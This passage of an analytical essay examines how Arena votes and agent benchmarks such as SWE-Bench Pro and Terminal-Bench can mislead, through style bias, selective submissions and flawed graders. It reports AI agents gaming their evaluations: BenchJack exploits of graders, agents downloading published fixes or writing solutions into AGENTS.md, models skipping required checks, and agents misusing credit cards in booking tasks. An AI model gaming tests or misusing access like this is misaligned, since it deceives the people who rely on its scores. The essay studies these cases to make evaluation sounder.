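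Style control subtracts this advantage. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Subtracting the 43 points for length leaves a lead of 27, so we would expect the model to win 54% of votes if both wrote equally long answers.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed in 2024. Several models could share a rank.

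| | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top model stayed in first place, so voters cared about more than style. But Grok-2-mini, which had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, ended up 14 places below it.

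Style control could overcorrect. If an answer is longer because it works through the problem properly, the adjustment would take away credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials of length and formatting, which would show how much of the effect is due to style. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, style control is now the default view of the text ranking, so the 54% in the September example probably applies to answers of similar length and formatting.

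Voters also tend to prefer cheerful answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of that advantage seems to come from other differences between the answers, because the estimated effect of tone was small once the analysis controlled for length and formatting. Emoji had almost no effect.

### Citations that support nothing

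A citation is supposed to show that a claim is true, whereas length and cheerfulness are partly matters of taste. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web and found that voters preferred answers with more citations. To check whether the citations supported the claims, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 conversations.

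Answers with more citations that supported their claims tended to win more votes (coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more citations to irrelevant pages (0.273). On the same assumption about scale as before, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason. But if voters had been opening the links, we would expect a clear difference between the two coefficients.

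The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong when people asked for a simple fact (0.156, compared with 0.334 over all requests). This may be because padding is easier to recognise when the question has a short answer.

### Preferred models and factual models

In July 2026, Arena compared its users' votes with the correctness of the answers. It extracted more than two million claims from answers in about 170,000 paired comparisons, which it calls battles, and used AI agents with web search to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. By these estimates, about 87% of claims in the general text battles were true, and 89% in the search battles.

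A whole answer is less likely to be entirely true than a single claim is, and a text answer contained five checkable claims on average. If each claim had an independent 87% chance of being true, about half of five-claim answers would contain no false claims. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share should be higher, but voters would still often see false claims.

Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than others, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal". Voters' ratings of new models have risen over time for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's models have steadily become more factual. Claude models tend to do better with voters, and OpenAI's newest models on factuality.

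This is the most direct evidence so far that the models users prefer are not necessarily the most correct, but it has limits. The checkers are AI systems that make mistakes, and if the models differ little in factuality, the relation between votes and factuality would be weak even if voters were good judges. Factuality is also only part of a good answer, since a model that refuses every request makes no false claims. Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%.

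The check can verify a statement about a programming library, but it doesn't run programs, so it can't show whether code works. In Arena's coding section, people vote on web pages and applications that models build for them. They can see the layout and try the buttons, but a shop owner comparing two sales dashboards would still have to look up the refunds to check the figures. Arena hasn't published a comparison of these votes with hidden tests, as it did for facts, so scores from automatic tests are a better guide to whether code is correct.

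### What votes capture

Most requests have no answer key. Only 19.3% of requests in Search Arena were for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things such as recommendations, analysis or creative writing. The person who wrote the request often knows best what would satisfy it. An automatic test can't easily measure whether an email sounds right or an explanation makes sense to the person who needed it.

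Voters also agree with experts more often than chance. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Experts and users would agree this often if each independently picked the better answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%). Some of the agreement could also come from shared tastes, because experts may like long answers too.

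Random mistakes mostly cancel out over millions of votes, so even a crowd of mediocre judges can rank models accurately. But a preference that many voters share, such as one for longer answers, still biases the ranking.

Arena argues that it isn't wrong to reward style, because clear writing and good formatting help people understand an answer. This is fair, since someone who gives up on a correct but unreadable answer gains nothing from it. But good presentation can also hide an error, and a vote doesn't show whether the presentation helped the voter understand the answer or kept them from noticing a mistake.

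### The best of several scores

Developers can also raise their ratings by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles and found that several large companies had done this under codenames. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

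As with the 11 prompt sentences, choosing the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters the same model three times. Its true rating is 1200, but each test is equally likely to come out 20 points too high or 20 points too low. All three are too low only one time in eight, so a developer who publishes the best score reports 1220 seven times in eight and 1180 otherwise, an average of 1215. A rival who tests an equally good model once averages 1200.

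The size of the gain depends on how much the scores vary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in its main text. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can calculate the standard deviation each figure implies.

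| | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Arena's reply | 50 | 11 | 5 |

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice on the real site. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical entries would gain about 17 points on average. This is far less than 100, but more than half the gap between first and 22nd place in September 2026.

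The two scores were within each other's margins of error, as Arena pointed out, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. The benefit shrinks as people keep voting after the release. If 2,000 test votes put a model at 1220 and the next 18,000 put it at its true 1200, its combined rating will be about 1202.

Real differences between versions don't shrink like this. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, and some of that gap may have been real. Arena says that helping developers find their best version is good, but the version that wins the most votes may simply write longer or more cheerful answers.

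Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as its judge, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

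### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick that seemed to be tuned for votes and differed from the one people could download. Readers could tell from its name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that it was experimental, but not how it differed.

After users asked questions, Arena issued a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had interpreted the rules in a way that Arena did not expect. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policy.

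Later that month, LMArena adjusted its ranking for tone as well as length and formatting, and the experimental Maverick was one of the models that dropped, so some of its votes had been for its style. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its leaderboard rank would have downloaded a different model, which those voters had never judged.

### What Arena changed

Arena replied to Singh and colleagues that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also changed some of the rules. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in May, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the score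 of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it had enough new votes.

The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

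Arena has not adopted the critics' main proposal, which was to publish every score, including those of private versions. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its current policy it promises to share only portions of the data. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that it favours them.

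Voters can also cheat. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) showed that a user could ask both models to identify themselves before answering and then vote for a favourite. Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find and remove such conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. It also limits repeated prompts, which removes about another 10%, and since September 2025 it has discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters can't detect voters who recognise a favourite model from its writing.

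Honest voters have biases unrelated to the answers. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, as it does for answer length.

### Voting on set-ups

A few entries in Arena's coding section name a scaffold as well as a model, such as GPT-5.4 running in Codex. A vote for one of these entries is for the combination, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. To compare two skills this way, Arena would have to run the same model with each skill on the same request and hide which was which.

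Skill marketplaces do nothing like this. They also have no equivalent of style control, because an install count doesn't record what the output looked like or what the user turned down.

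## Leaderboards for agents and their scaffolds

Agent leaderboards rank entries by the share of automatic tests they pass. A long answer or a tidy layout doesn't help an entry pass, so the rankings should favour set-ups that work over ones that merely look good. But an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, and a single score leaves out much of what a user would want to know.

### How a benchmark scores a run

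SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that developers made to real projects. The agent gets a copy of the project as it was before the change and a description of what the new code should do. When the agent finishes editing, a program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct change, while others already pass and should continue to pass (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

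Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they complete by typing commands in a container, an isolated computer environment. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the benchmark's tests check only the container's final state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. The leaderboard lists each pairing of model and scaffold in its own row.

A high leaderboard rank can help a scaffold gain users. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the leaderboard as a source of credibility for developers and a guide for people choosing an agent. Companies also advertise their scores. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a company that promotes its scaffold with a 2.4-point lead over Claude Code when both use the same model.

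Users don't seem to follow the scores closely, though. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the benchmark scores of 50 agents and a combined measure of stars, downloads and installs. This is weak evidence, because they gave agents without published scores a neutral 0.5 and closed products without public counts a zero for adoption. Among the 35 agents with public repositories, a combination of benchmark scores and favourable online comments had a correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars, but the comments could account for much of that. Measuring the effect of rank itself would require tracking a scaffold's installs as its rank changed.

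### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) showed how easily a program could get a high benchmark score by cheating. The paper's tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, work out how it is graded and search for weaknesses. The agent then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without attempting the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

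BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its programs got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the program succeeded on fewer than 90% of tasks.

The most damaging flaws affected every task in a benchmark. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on results that the agent could change. Others left the answers where the agent could find them or ran the agent's code inside the grader. Less serious flaws included giving credit for matching a few words and using AI judges that an agent could influence with text in its answer.

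The ten audited benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, which provide much of the evidence on whether skills and scaffolds help. The audit shows what deliberate cheating could achieve, but that doesn't make any published score false. Comparisons of one agent with and without a skill are also less vulnerable than rankings, because an agent that takes shortcuts may do so in both conditions.

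Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original programs almost never worked, but BenchJack found new ways to cheat when it audited the repaired versions. The repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers repeated the process on those four. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on each were exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks. A more skilled attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

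Agents could still easily exploit Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified after the first repair. Small fixes do little when an agent can interfere with its own grading, so benchmarks with this problem need a new design. Dan and colleagues made a redesigned version of SWE-Bench Pro that applies the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, so nothing else the agent did can affect the result.

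### Agents that look up the answer

Agents also take shortcuts when nobody has told them to. Liu and Han gave agents web access in some early runs, and the agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those results and removed web access.

Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 would account for about 16 points on the 731-task benchmark, although the model might have failed a few of them on a second attempt even with access to GitHub.

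Looking up an existing fix can be sensible in ordinary work. But a developer with a new bug has no published fix for the agent to find, so she could easily expect too much from a scaffold that ranked highly by looking up fixes.

Shortcuts seem to be less common when the agent can't download the answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks without internet access that they could complete honestly or by cheating, such as by skipping a required check. The models cheated in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. Simple changes to the environment reduced cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate.

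### Submissions that broke the rules

BenchJack's programs were never submitted to a leaderboard, but some companies have submitted improper results to Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* distinguishes cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole.

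OpenBlock Labs broke the rules twice with its agent OB-1. In September 2025, it submitted a score that seemed high enough for first place, but it had given the agent 30 minutes for every task when most had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench accepted that this was an honest mistake. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 still came first.

The second case was more serious, because OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions to the tasks inside its agent, OB-1. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes examining OB-1's package on 13 March 2026, when the agent held first place. Monk Z works on a rival agent, but Terminal-Bench also reports the hidden solutions. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

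Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to submit a new one. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself an AGENTS.md file. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench set those runs' scores to zero, which is now its penalty for reward hacking.

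One improper success can change the order near the top of a leaderboard. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood on 27 April, when Codex led with 82.0% and ForgeCode was second with 81.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points, and one more solved task would have put ForgeCode first. Both scores had margins of error of at least two points, so their order was weak evidence of which was better.

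These cases involve only three companies, and the leaderboard had 124 rows by then. Most submitters may well have followed the rules, but outsiders can catch only cheating that leaves public evidence.

### Whether elaborate scaffolds earn their complexity

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that leaderboards which ignore cost encourage needlessly complex and expensive agents. At the time, the scaffold could make a large difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The gap between scaffolds was much smaller with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% in the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent and 77.6% in the far larger OpenHands.

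Single scores like these don't show how much of a difference is due to chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same set-up differed by up to six points, more than twice the 2.4-point lead in the advertisement. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds without internet access, repeated many of the runs, and compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same one. The table gives success rates in percent for the four models they tested on a large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged where they ran a model-scaffold pairing twice.

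| | Mini-SWE-Agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. All seven models also attempted a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of those tasks, and so did repeating a run with the same setup.

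Some differences between scaffolds were real, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the others. The gap coincided with replies that reached the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. As with skills, a scaffold recommended for one model may be a poor choice for another.

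Scaffolds also varied in cost. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold's token use on a fixed model nearly doubled over 35 successive releases, with no significant gain in results.

Two other comparisons favour the minimal scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, using Mini-SWE-Agent and three alternatives. Across the 12 pairings of a model with an alternative, the alternative did clearly worse than Mini-SWE-Agent in five and clearly better in none. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.3% in Mini-SWE-Agent, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. Gaps of this size would need repeated runs to confirm. With the weaker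 MiniMax-M2.7, scores ranged from 56.1% to 58.1% across all the scaffolds.

The choice of scaffold can matter a lot when time is short. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. A user who can leave an agent running overnight might therefore get the same results from either scaffold, despite their very different scores.

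Elaborate scaffolds can also have benefits that the benchmarks don't measure. Barbaste and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a tested result, that a few basic tools bring most of the improvement in success, and that further work on a scaffold mainly improves safety, ease of use and the ability to add features. For example, a permission system that stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder may matter a lot to the user even if it never raises the pass rate.

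### What one score leaves out

Two systems with similar overall scores can have very different abilities. In Dan and colleagues' revised SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Mini-SWE-Agent solved 94.9% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code solved 93.2%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, Gemini solved 58.8% and Claude 88.2%. The overall ranking would badly mislead someone choosing a system for difficult work.

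An average also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

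Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents generally handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The consistency measure explains some of this. An agent that goes from passing a task 10% of the time to 50% becomes more useful, but its score for consistent outcomes drops from 0.64 to 0. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so the results can't show whether some scaffolds are more reliable than others.

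On τ-bench, the agents' most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But a pass rate counts a wrong refund the same as a request the agent failed to complete, even though a shop owner would probably mind one wrong refund more than several incomplete requests.

Models without a scaffold are also inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

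Those five models got at least one answer right in every group, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently. The scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

### Passing the tests and joining the project

Code that passes every test may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects whether they would accept code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

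Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 points below their automatic test scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the problem.

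METR doesn't conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have helped, and developers say that providing these is one use of context files. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes.

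The study used a single scaffold, so we don't know whether a scaffold that passes more tests also produces more acceptable code. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models, so ranking models by maintainers' decisions could give a different order than ranking them by test results.

### How leaderboards can improve on word of mouth

A leaderboard's flaws can at least be found and fixed, since a benchmark's organisers can correct a faulty task and score every entry again. Nobody can rerun the experience behind a friend's recommendation of a scaffold or a marketplace's count of installs.

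Such corrections can be extensive. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, in a review on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours. They gave each corrected description to an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, and kept it only if that engineer's code passed the tests.

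Faulty tasks don't always distort the ranking. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958). A user who only wanted to know which agent was best would have received nearly the same advice from either version.

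Published records of agents' runs make cheating easier to find. According to NIST, the US standards agency, SWE-bench's public records let outsiders work out how a loophole had affected its rankings. Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every successful run and uses an AI judge to check it for reward hacking. Its team plans to publish the judge so that developers can check their results before submitting them. The company that makes the Laguna models already uses a similar judge on its own benchmark runs, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that it found no significant cheating.

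Organisers can also run the agents themselves. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) describe 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, all on the same testing system, which cost about $40,000. They used language models to help search the records and found agents looking for a benchmark's answers online and misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. They published all the records so that others could look for problems they had missed.

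Secret tasks offer further protection, since nobody can hide the answers in an agent without knowing the questions. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes. NIST suggests publishing a representative sample and keeping the rest hidden.

These safeguards make a leaderboard better evidence of success on its tasks than a demonstration or an install count, but small differences in rank still aren't meaningful. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 445 tasks would detect a real five-point difference between scaffolds about four times in five. With 45 tasks, it would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time. The developer choosing between two closely ranked scaffolds would do better to compare their costs and try both on her own work.
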